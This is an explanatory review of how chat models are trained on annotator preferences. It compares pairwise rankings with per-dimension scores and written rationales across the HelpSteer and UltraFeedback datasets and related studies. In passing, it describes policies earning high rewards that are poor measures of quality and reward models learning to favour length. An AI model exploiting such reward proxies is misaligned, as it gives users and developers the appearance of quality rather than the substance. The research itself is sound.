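# Training language models on per-dimension scores and written rationales instead of pairwise rankings alone

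## What annotators record and what pairwise ranking keeps

Preference training is a late stage in making a chat model. Developers take a language model that already follows instructions, collect judgments of its responses, and train it to write more of what the judges liked. The usual method uses only which of two responses to the same prompt won. Annotators, who may be people or other language models, often record much more. They may score each response on named qualities, called dimensions, such as accuracy or concision, and they may write out the reasons for their choice, called a rationale. Several research groups have tried to train on this extra material. Whether it is worth using depends on how much the model already learns from the choices alone.

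### From a choice to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline. A model writes two responses to a prompt and an annotator picks one. Developers use a large collection of these picks to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The language model being trained, called the policy, then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

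To get from picks to numbers, most of this work relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of contests from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their qualities:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

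With $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser, training the reward model means minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the winner's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 when the loser's is higher by 2. It depends only on the gap, so rewards of 3 and 1 give the same loss as rewards of 103 and 101. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt does not change the predicted preferences. We therefore cannot tell from a Bradley–Terry reward whether both responses to a prompt were excellent or both were poor.

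The reinforcement learning step maximises the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output has drifted from that of a reference model, usually the model it started as. The penalty is useful because a reward model is accurate on responses like those in its training data, and a policy that produces very different responses can get high rewards that are poor measures of quality.

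Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. The policy that best solves the penalised problem has a known form: it is the reference model's probability for each response, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. Solving that equation for $r$ gives $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry formula the prompt term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy $\pi_\theta$ itself:

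$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big), \qquad h(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $h$ replaces the reward model's score. Each update makes the winning text more probable and the losing text less probable, and the change is larger when the policy currently ranks the two in the wrong order.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps reinforcement learning but drops the extra network that older algorithms train to estimate how much reward to expect. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses (64 in that paper's main run), and a reward model scores them all. The algorithm computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. This step needs a correction when there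 are several rewards, which is covered later. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

There are dozens of other training objectives, but none can recover information lost during annotation. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) compares 33 objectives. Twenty-five can be reduced to a standard algebraic form, and ten of those, including DPO, turn out to be identical. GRPO is among the eight that cannot, because the effect of a given pair of responses depends on which others are in the group. However, if its reward model is trained only on winners and losers, GRPO has no further information about the annotators' judgments.

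### The Suez record

In an invented example, a prompt asks when the Suez Canal opened and why it mattered. An annotator scores each of two responses from 0 to 4 on three dimensions.

| Dimension | Response A | Response B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Completeness | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Concision | 4 | 1 | +3 |

The annotator prefers A and writes, "B gives the wrong year and repeats itself; A leaves out the effect on trade." That sentence contains three atomic reasons, meaning points that someone could check separately.

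Pairwise ranking keeps "A beats B" and throws away the rest. The reward model never learns that B was the more complete response, or that A has a hole in it. DPO raises the probability of A's entire text, hole included, and lowers the probability of B's entire text, including the passage on trade that earned it a 4 for completeness. Six scores with five possible values each can form 15,625 different tables, and every one of them ends up as one of two labels. (The real loss is smaller than that suggests, since annotators disagree and dimensions tend to move together, which the next section measures.)

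In other pairs the complete response will beat the incomplete one, so with enough comparisons the reward model can learn that people value completeness, accuracy and brevity all at once. This requires those qualities to vary independently often enough in the data, and Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *HelpSteer* that they often don't. Since preference data do not specify what made the winner better, a model can learn to reward something else that winners have in common, usually length. If longer responses win more often because they contain more relevant facts, "longer is better" fits the labels nearly as well as "more relevant facts are better".

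Some annotators also record how strongly they prefer the winner, and there are two simple ways to use that. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, write the strength as $m$, with 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. The margin version of the loss, which they take from earlier work, puts $m$ inside the sigmoid, and the scaled version, which is their own, puts it in front:

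$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The margin form pushes the winner's reward to lead by about $m$ points. The scaled form amounts to showing the model a strong preference two or three times. Both are improvements in principle, but each still uses only one number per pair. A strength of 2 for A over B would not indicate that the problem with B was its year.

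Dimension scores have gaps too. An accuracy score of 1 shows that B got something wrong but not what, which is little help in a response of several thousand words, as *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out. The scores also don't determine which response someone will prefer. Someone writing an essay on nineteenth-century shipping might see the same scores, choose B and fix the year. Even a single overall score can miss a preference. When annotators in the HelpSteer2-Preference data gave two responses equal marks for helpfulness, they still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. So the label, the scores and the rationale overlap, but none of them includes all the information in the other two.

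### What the public datasets contain

Much of the research draws on a few public datasets. The main human-annotated series comes from the chip company NVIDIA. For the first release, HelpSteer, a 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model wrote four responses to each prompt. Annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, rating it independently of the others. To qualify, annotators had to pass a test on 35 sample responses.

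HelpSteer defines correctness as including all the pertinent facts and making no errors, which combines two of the Suez dimensions. Response B, with its wrong year and full account of trade, would get a middling correctness score that hides the contrast the annotator noticed. Verbosity and complexity describe a response but don't measure its quality. A verbosity of 4 means a great deal of detail, which the user may or may not have wanted, so simply adding up the five scores doesn't give a measure of overall quality.

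*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five dimensions but changed the procedure. At least three people scored each response, and each person rated the two responses to a prompt consecutively, so that a large difference in quality would produce a large difference in scores. NVIDIA and its vendor, Scale AI, filtered out about half of all annotations.

HelpSteer2-Preference adds the missing preferences and written justifications to the same responses. After scoring on the five dimensions, annotators chose one of six grades of preference, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They could reject both responses as invalid but could not call a tie. The dataset is the closest real counterpart to the Suez record, and the researchers believed it was the first open general-purpose preference dataset with reasons written by people. After filtering,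 it contains only 7,118 pairs.

HelpSteer3 is much larger and drops the dimension scores. Its two parts draw on the same pool of prompts, which covers general requests, science, code and 13 languages other than English. In the feedback part, annotators wrote 50 to 250 words on each response. They began with a fixed phrase calling the response not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful, so the text includes a rough overall grade. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the preference part, in which annotators gave a graded choice from −3 to 3 and justified it in 10 to 50 words. The rules for both parts forbade annotators to use language models.

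*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human annotators. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a rationale for each score. It received all four responses to a prompt together, which was meant to keep its scoring consistent. In a separate pass, it wrote an overall critique of each response with advice on improving it.

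| Dataset | Size | What the annotators recorded | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 37,120 responses | Five scores, 0–4 | About 200 people in the US |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts | Five scores, 0–4 | About 1,000 people in the US |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 7,118 pairs from HelpSteer2 | Graded preference and justification, on top of the five scores | People, through Scale AI |
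| HelpSteer3, feedback | 81,642 responses | Free-text feedback with an overall helpfulness phrase | Over 7,000 people |
| HelpSteer3, preference | 40,476 pairs | Graded preference and short justification | Over 6,400 people |
| UltraFeedback | 255,864 responses to 63,967 prompts | Four scores, 1–5, each with a rationale, plus a critique | GPT-4 |

Anyone who wants dimension scores and written reasons for the same response therefore has a choice between a few thousand human records and a quarter of a million from GPT-4. HelpSteer3-Preference, which introduces a rival dataset, cites an accuracy of 86.0% for GPT-4 on RewardBench, an older test of reward models, well behind the best models trained on human data. It also notes GPT-4's known bias toward its own responses. But when Cui and colleagues trained a reward model only on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 scores, it agreed with human choices 66.8%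 of the time on average across four human-labelled datasets, against 60.1% for the best earlier open model with a full set of results. So GPT-4's scores carry information about what people prefer, but not enough to make the two kinds of annotation interchangeable.

### Old annotations and new responses

Every record in these datasets describes an existing response. DPO trains on the same responses that the annotators read, so a method that builds on it can look up their scores. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new responses that nobody has scored. Given the Suez prompt, for example, it might write a response C that has the right year and a good paragraph on trade but makes a false claim about who paid for the canal. The scores (4, 2, 4) were given to A and the comment "repeats itself" was about B, so neither applies to C.

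In practice, a model produces the annotation for C. It can predict the scores. HelpSteer2 added a linear layer to a large language model to turn its internal state at the end of a response into five numbers, one per dimension, then trained it to reduce the squared error against the human scores. A model can also predict the words. Wang and colleagues trained one on the HelpSteer3 feedback to write comments on responses it has never seen, and Cui and colleagues trained one on GPT-4's critiques to do the same. Atomic reasons can also become checks that apply to any response to the same prompt, such as whether the response gives 1869 as the year, though a model still has to do the checking.

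From then on the policy learns from predictions, and the predictions get worse as the policy changes. *DeepSeekMath* helps explain why developers accept this. It compared training on correct responses sampled once from the starting model with training on correct responses sampled afresh from the policy as it improved. The two methods did about equally well early on, when the policy still resembled the starting model, but fresh sampling later did clearly better on two benchmarks. The paper also warns that an old reward model may no longer be good enough for the current policy, and it recommends retraining the reward model on the policy's newer responses, mixed with 10% of older data. The comparison used maths problems, where labelling new solutions takes very little effort because a rule can check the final answer, whereas somebody has to read new answers about the Suez Canal to label them.

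Three benchmarks recur in the results that follow. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measures whether a reward model prefers a correct response to one with a subtle error, including when the wrong response is longer or more heavily formatted. *JudgeBench* (2024) measures whether a judge or reward model can pick the objectively correct response in hard pairs on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. It has 350 pairs, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Arena Hard v2 measures the finished policy on 500 hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, judged by GPT-4.1 or Gemini-2.5, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*. The first version of Arena Hard used other prompts and another judge, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

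A reward model that scores well on a benchmark does not always train a good policy. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the HelpSteer3 preferences with the scaled Bradley–Terry loss, without the written justifications, and used them to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on new responses. The reward model trained on English data scored 79.9% on RM-Bench and raised the policy's score on the first version of Arena Hard from 62.4 to 87.0. The one trained on multilingual data scored higher on RM-Bench, at 82.4%, but raised the policy's score only to 69.8. This may be partly because response length influenced the English reward model's scores much more, which RM-Bench penalizes and the Arena Hard judge may not have. Whatever the reason, graded preferences alone produced a gain of nearly 25 points, which will be hard to beat by adding scores and reasons.

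## How much scores and reasons add to a preference label

A pairwise preference label records only that an annotator preferred response A to response B. Dimension scores and written reasons can also show how far apart the responses are in quality, whether each is better in some respect, whether either is good, and why the annotator chose A. Training a reward model on many plain choices can recover some of this information. The scores also overlap, and annotators disagree about them, so they add much less useful information than the same number of independent, reliable scores would.

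### What a choice leaves out

Pairwise choices can show how much better one response is than another, but only if the comparisons are repeated. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains that the Bradley–Terry model assumes each annotator misjudges a response's quality by a different amount, and that the differences between these errors follow a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. A slightly better response then wins slightly more than half of its comparisons and a much better one wins nearly all of them, so the gap in quality can be calculated from the win rate. This works for public chatbot leaderboards, one of which collected 1.7 million votes on 130 models, or over 26,000 comparisons per model. In preference training, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so it has no win rate, and the reward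 model has to estimate the gap from how similar responses fared elsewhere. An annotator who scores one response 4 and the other 1 provides the size of the gap directly.

Collecting more comparisons between responses to the same prompt does not help measure absolute quality, because pairwise data identify only differences in reward (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Wang and colleagues note in *HelpSteer2* that a response with a Bradley–Terry reward of 4 on one prompt may be worse than a response with a reward of 2 on another, whereas a predicted helpfulness score is meant to have the same meaning on both. When they turned their own scores into pairs for DPO, they had to discard every pair with equal helpfulness, whether both answers were excellent or both were useless, which left 7,221 of roughly 10,100 training pairs. Sun and colleagues argue for letting annotators compare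 responses to different prompts, which would help put rewards on a common scale. The mathematics allows this, but it's hard to see how someone would judge an account of the Suez Canal against a sonnet, for example.

Conflicts between dimensions and the cause of a choice are hard to recover because two responses differ in many ways at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. We assume that Brown's small classes influenced the choice and that its place in the alphabet did not. A standard Bradley–Terry model has no such background knowledge, so it treats every difference among its input features as an equally plausible cause. In the Suez record, the scores narrow the possible causes, and the comment narrows them further to a wrong year and some repetition.

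### From 13.9 bits to 1.3 dimensions

Information theory measures all this in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so a binary preference label carries at most one. A score with five possible values carries at most log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, and the six scores in the Suez record carry at most

$$6 \times \log_2 5 \approx 13.9 \text{ bits}$$

(A written reason has no comparable ceiling, since it can be any length, but many of its bits go on wording.)

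A score table would carry 13.9 bits only if all 15,625 possible tables were equally common, but real scores cluster. In HelpSteer2, for example, coherence averages 3.64 on a five-point scale from 0 to 4, because modern language models rarely write incoherently. A score with that average can carry at most about 1.1 bits.

Correlation between dimensions causes a bigger loss. If accurate responses also tend to be complete and concise, the second and third scores are largely predictable from the first. One way to measure this is the effective number of dimensions, which uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the table of correlations. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variation along one of the independent directions in which the scores move:

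$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Three uncorrelated dimensions have eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 1, so the effective number of dimensions is 3. If every pair is correlated at 0.8, the eigenvalues are 2.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the effective number falls to 9 / 6.84, or about 1.3. Adding more dimensions with the same correlation raises this only slightly, and it stays below 1.6 even with a hundred dimensions.

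The figure of 1.3 understates the value of the scores in one respect. If the score differences between two responses are normally distributed and also correlated at 0.8, two dimensions will favour opposite responses in about one pair in five. Dimension scores could change what a model learns from those pairs, such as the Suez one, but they mostly repeat the label in the rest.

*Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) reports an extreme case. GPT-4.1 read about 9,000 customer-support conversations and scored each on five axes: overall satisfaction, the agent, the outcome, the product and the customer's effort. The axes correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.94, so by the formula above, the five are equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.3 uncorrelated axes. Adding the other axes to the overall score did not improve predictions of the customers' own ratings. Hong and Potteiger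 still think the breakdown is worth having because it helps identify what a customer was unhappy about. That is a reasonable case for using it in diagnosis, but a reward model needs to predict preferences.

### Correlation and agreement in HelpSteer2

HelpSteer2's human scores are less uniform. The table gives each dimension's correlation with helpfulness and the agreement between annotators, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

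| Dimension | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.943 | 0.472 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.498 | 0.169 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.181 | 0.293 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.060 | 0.342 | 0.548 |

Some of the improvement came from clearer guidelines and dropping unreliable annotators. Some came from keeping the annotations that agreed best, which raises kappa whether or not the scores become more accurate.

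The pattern is unfortunate for anyone hoping to get five signals from five scores. Annotators agree well about correctness, but correctness nearly duplicates helpfulness: two dimensions correlated at 0.943 amount to about 1.06. The dimensions that differ most from helpfulness are the ones on which annotators agree least. (For coherence, part of the reason is that nearly every response scores high, which leaves little variation to agree about.)

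A model can learn about correctness from a single overall judgment. When Wang and colleagues used DPO to train a policy on pairs chosen only by helpfulness, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose from 60.3% to 63.2%. They attribute the gain to the correlation between helpfulness and correctness. They also argue that predicting verbosity separately helps a reward model avoid mistaking length for quality.

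### The halo effect

A high correlation can be real, since a response with the wrong facts usually is less helpful. It can also come from the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes a standard definition: "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes". An annotator annoyed by the wrong year in response B might mark its completeness as 2 instead of 4. A and B would then tie on completeness, and the one conflict in the Suez record would disappear. The correlation alone cannot show how often this happens, because bad responses and annoyed annotators produce the same pattern of scores.

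Asking annotators to consider specific dimensions can also change the overall preference those dimensions are meant to explain. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared overall quality scores from annotators who had been asked to check for specific errors with scores from annotators who had not. The first group's overall scores correlated more strongly with every type of error.

Language models also show a halo effect. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), researchers asked a language model to assess business models and added a sentence to the prompt claiming that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed one of them. The famous names shifted the annotations by 12 to 13 percentage points. But a model's scores on different dimensions don't always move together. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) compared 200 human reviews of AI-written feedback for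 students with 2,000 reviews by a model. Several dimensions were positively correlated in the human reviews, while most pairs of dimensions in the model's reviews had correlations near zero. The model's scores would do very well on the effective-dimensions formula, but random numbers would too, so low correlation is good news only when the scores also agree with some outside standard.

### Are comparisons more reliable than ratings?

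In the most carefully matched study, pairwise comparisons produced a more consistent ordering than ratings did, which supports a common argument for sticking to pairwise choices, that people compare better than they rate. But the comparisons took far longer and could not replace the ratings.

People use rating scales differently. If a harsh annotator takes a point off everything, their scores distort averages across annotators, but their choice between two responses stays the same. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters with 15 specialists in Chinese painting. Each specialist judged 50 paintings from one of three categories on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They first scored every painting from 1 to 5 on each dimension. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of the same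 paintings, choosing a winner or a tie on each dimension. This produced 3,750 scores and 45,900 comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues kept reference paintings for the score levels on screen throughout the ratings, but the specialists' average scores still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. The researchers converted each specialist's ratings and comparisons into separate rankings of the 50 paintings, then measured agreement between specialists with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. It was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparisons improved agreement most on overall quality and artistic conception, and least on coloration.

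Kendall's W somewhat favors the comparisons, because on each dimension a painting appeared in about 24 of them but received only one score. To match each comparison with a single pair of scores, Zhao and colleagues also converted the scores into wins, losses and ties on the same 612 pairs. Agreement, measured by another kappa statistic, was then 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. The comparisons still have an advantage, but it is modest and neither figure is high. The specialists had also seen every painting before they began comparing, which may have raised their agreement on the comparisons.

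The comparisons also took about fifteen times as long as the ratings. The 15 people spent about 108 hours in total on comparisons, or more than 7 hours each, and about 7 hours in total on ratings, or half an hour each. One would hope for a better ranking from that much extra work. A team with 108 hours to spend could instead collect ratings from many more people and average out some of their quirks.

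The comparisons also had to be combined with ratings, because they ranked paintings only within each category. They couldn't show whether the best landscape was better than the best figure painting, or whether either deserved a 5. The researchers therefore set the scale using a few paintings whose scores the specialists agreed on. With these reference paintings, two statistical methods for turning the comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.282 without them.

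For language-model responses, comparisons have a less clear advantage over ratings. HelpSteer2's annotators rated both responses and then chose between them. Before any filtering, Wang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.489 for the graded preferences, barely above the 0.465 for the initial helpfulness ratings. They then excluded the 22% of pairs where the annotators' preferences averaged out to roughly zero. Removing the hardest cases would make any method look more reliable, and kappa for the final preferences reached 0.878, against 0.791 for helpfulness.

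The two kinds of judgment also overlap a lot in these data, where the preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the helpfulness scores. By contrast, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that ratings and choices disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons judged by humans, and in 59.4% of a much larger set judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Differences between the studies probably explain most of this gap. The 2023 study collected ratings and choices separately, took all its responses from one small model, and counted a disagreement whenever one method gave a tie and the other gave a winner. Pairs whose ratings and choices disagreed were also closer in quality. People did not agree much with one another even when they used the same method. A fourth annotator's choices matched the verdict of the first three only 62.7% of the time, counting a tie on just one side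 as half a match.

But noise didn't explain all of the inconsistency. For some pairs, annotators gave the higher rating to a response packed with information but chose the more accurate one when comparing the two directly. Annotators seem to attend to different qualities when rating than when comparing, so neither method is a perfect check on the other. The difference matters in evaluation, too. Bansal and colleagues found that whether ratings or choices looked like the better training data depended on which of the two the evaluators used.

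Comparisons by models cost more as well. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, partly because they ran each comparison in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first response. The number of comparisons also grows faster with the number of responses, so five responses to a prompt need five ratings but ten comparisons to cover every pair.

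### What reward models already represent

If a reward model learns the dimensions from choices alone, collecting scores on them adds less than the human data would suggest. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models do learn them this way. A reward model represents a response as a long list of numbers, then reduces the list to a single reward. Huo and colleagues froze each model and trained a simple linear classifier to predict a human label from the list. They did this for harmlessness, using a separate safety dataset, and for the five HelpSteer dimensions. Each classifier had roughly 10,000 to 15,000 training examples and about 1,000 test examples. The easy version of the task had two labels, such as correct and incorrect, and the hard version added a third in between.

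On the easy version, the classifiers averaged 75.2% with LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model used as a baseline, and 79.6% with a reward model built from it by training on preferences. Harmlessness rose from 80.4% to 90.9%, while every other dimension rose by between 2 and 5 points. On the hard version, the average rose from 62.0% to 67.0%, and correctness reached only 51.5%. So the chat model already represented much of what the annotators were scoring, preference training added a little, and fine distinctions in correctness remained difficult. None of the reward models tested did well on all six dimensions.

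These percentages can be misleading. Classifiers for five reward models of different sizes and origins all scored exactly 90.9% on the easy version of complexity, a result they would also get by always giving the more common answer. Even when a classifier succeeds, it shows only that the information is somewhere in the model. The final step that computes the reward may ignore that information, and the classifier needed thousands of human dimension scores to find it.

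Huo and colleagues offer evidence that the representations matter for training. They built ten reward models, used each to train a policy, and found that classifier accuracy on a dimension correlated at more than 0.8 with the policy's win rate on it. But the ten models came from just two base models and five amounts of preference data, so more data could have improved both figures independently. In a more direct test, they discarded training samples whose representations were far from those typical of any known dimension, because they expected the reward for such responses to be less reliable. The policy's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%, while discarding the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%. In this test, the dimension labels improved training even though the reward was still a single number.

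### When there are few comparisons

Everything so far suggests that extra annotation should help most when a model has seen too few choices to work out what explains them. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this by trying to learn individual people's preferences from 20 choices per person. They ran one experiment on moral dilemmas with 450 participants and another on films with 449.

Before the experiments, a language model wrote reasons for choosing either side in many sample pairs and condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as privacy for the dilemmas and emotional depth for the films. The researchers then located each dimension in the options' numerical representations. Some participants only made choices. Others also saw three statements after each choice about what it seemed to imply about their tastes. One group could keep or delete each statement, and another could change its strength,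 for example from "like" to "indifferent". This feedback is much more structured than a written rationale, but it gives the model some of the same information.

For each person, the method learns a list of ten weights $\theta$, one per dimension, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss summed over the person's choices, and the second penalizes large weights. The third pulls the weights toward $\bar\theta$, the weights implied by the person's feedback, with strength $\mu$. The feedback has a lot of influence after two or three choices, but its influence shrinks as more choices add to the first term.

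The largest gain did not need any feedback. Using the ten named dimensions instead of ten random directions improved predictions of choices the model had not seen by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Feedback had a smaller and less even effect on top of that:

| Type of feedback | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or delete each statement | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
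| Change the strength of each statement | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

As expected, feedback helped most after the first few choices, and after all 20 the models with and without it had nearly converged. Sessions took a median of about 14 minutes for dilemmas and 10 for films, and participants received $3.75. In the film experiment, people who could keep or delete statements clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that used their feedback, even though the feedback had not improved the predictions. Annotators' approval is therefore poor evidence that their reasons have improved a model.

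Twenty choices from one person give a reward model far less to learn from than the 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3, from which it can learn a lot about what people in general want without being told. The method may also transfer poorly to chatbot responses. The researchers derived 15 dimensions for those, including conciseness, structure and clarity, but the dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between responses, against roughly 15% to 17% in the other domains, and overlapped far more. They did not test that set on people. The case for collecting reasons is therefore strongest for a new domain or an individual user, where comparisons are scarce and the important dimensions are reasonably distinct.

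## Reward models that predict a score for each dimension

The most direct way to use dimension scores is to train a reward model to predict them. In the most closely matched comparison on chat responses, predicting five human scores worked slightly worse than predicting helpfulness alone. Predicting dimension scores has worked better as a second training task for a model that also learns from preferences, though some of the evidence relies on a questionable measure of quality.

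### How one model produces several scores

To build a reward model like HelpSteer2's, developers replace a language model's next-word layer with a much smaller one. For each dimension $k$, it computes one weighted sum of the model's internal state at the end of the response, a list of numbers written $f(x,y)$. Training reduces the squared difference between these predictions and the annotators' scores $s_k$:

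$$\hat{s}_k(x,y) = w_k^\top f(x,y), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(\hat{s}_k(x,y) - s_k\big)^2$$

Training a model to predict these scores is ordinary regression. Response A in the Suez record has scores of 4, 2 and 4. If the model predicts 3.5, 2.5 and 3, the loss is the sum of the squared errors, 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5.

Unlike Bradley–Terry rewards, these predictions stay on the annotators' scale, so a developer can, for example, discard every response with a predicted helpfulness below 3. HelpSteer2-Preference reports that its best Bradley–Terry model gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7 on one benchmark. Both kinds of model are fast because scoring a response takes about as much computation as generating one token, while a judge model may have to generate hundreds.

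The outputs share almost all of the model's billions of weights. If the list has 4,096 numbers, five outputs have only 20,480 weights of their own. Sharing lets the model apply what it learns from one dimension to another. But the loss doesn't require the accuracy output to depend on accuracy. If long responses in the training data usually have high accuracy scores, the output can rely on length, just as a Bradley–Terry reward can. When two dimensions are as closely correlated as helpfulness and correctness are in HelpSteer2, the model can fit both quite well with nearly the same weights.

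An example's label can also be unreliable on only some dimensions. *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions* (2026) estimates how much each training example affects the model's error on that same example, and treats a large effect as a sign of an unreliable label. In its video data, examples that looked unreliable on one dimension, such as how well the video matched its text prompt, often looked fine on visual quality. A measure pooled across dimensions missed many of these examples. This suggests cleaning the scores one dimension at a time, although an unusual example with a correct label can also have a large effect.

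### Ratings and preferences on the same responses

For years, regression and Bradley–Terry training were hard to compare because the models being compared were also trained on different datasets. HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) largely removed that problem by collecting preferences for responses that already had scores. Wang and colleagues trained all their models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. The second column of results shows models trained first to predict helpfulness and then on the preferences.

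| Training loss | Trained from the chat model | Trained after helpfulness regression |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on five dimensions | 92.4% | |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0% | |
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The five-dimension model scored 0.6 points below the helpfulness-only model on RewardBench. Its five predictions need weights to combine them into one reward, and the researchers gave it an unfair advantage by choosing those weights, from values between −1 and 1, on RewardBench. They also used RewardBench to choose among saved versions of every model, so a gap of half a point means little, but there is no sign that the other four scores help.

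The annotators' written justifications suggest why. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify them and found that 61% discussed correctness, 24% verbosity and only 8% complexity. A reward model that learns to predict complexity has learned a real property of responses, but one that people seldom cared about when choosing between them.

Extra dimensions may be more useful when they describe different parts of a task. *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (2025) uses a reward model that scores each step a software agent takes on five dimensions. Removing any one dimension lowered results on a test of Android phone tasks, by 6.9% for helpfulness and 0.8% for coherence. As in HelpSteer2, coherence contributed little because most of what the model scored was already coherent.

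Preference strength made a clearer difference than the extra dimensions. The scaled loss, which multiplies the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss by the strength $m$, beat the margin loss, which requires the preferred response to lead by about $m$. Suppose annotators strongly prefer A, so that $m = 3$, and the model correctly puts A ahead by 1. The margin loss is 2.13, higher than the ordinary loss of 1.31 when the model wrongly puts B ahead by 1. The scaled loss is 0.94. If the model instead puts B ahead by 3, the scaled loss is 9.15 and the margin loss is 6.00. The scaled loss therefore puts more weight on serious mistakes and less on widening a lead that is already correct.

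With preference strength included, Bradley–Terry training did about as well as regression with less data. It used the 6,766 pairs left after filtering, while the regression models trained on roughly 20,000 scored responses. Combining the two methods worked best. The researchers trained a model with helpfulness regression, then with scaled Bradley–Terry, and then exaggerated the change that the second stage had made to its weights. This last step raised its score to 94.1%, the highest of more than 140 models on the leaderboard on 1 October 2024.

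The second stage helped because it added new information, not just more training. When the researchers repeated it with pairs derived from the helpfulness scores, the model scored 92.9%, no better than the starting 93.0%. With real preferences, it scored 93.7%. This is a good reason to collect both an overall rating and a preference for the same responses, but it isn't evidence for rating five separate qualities.

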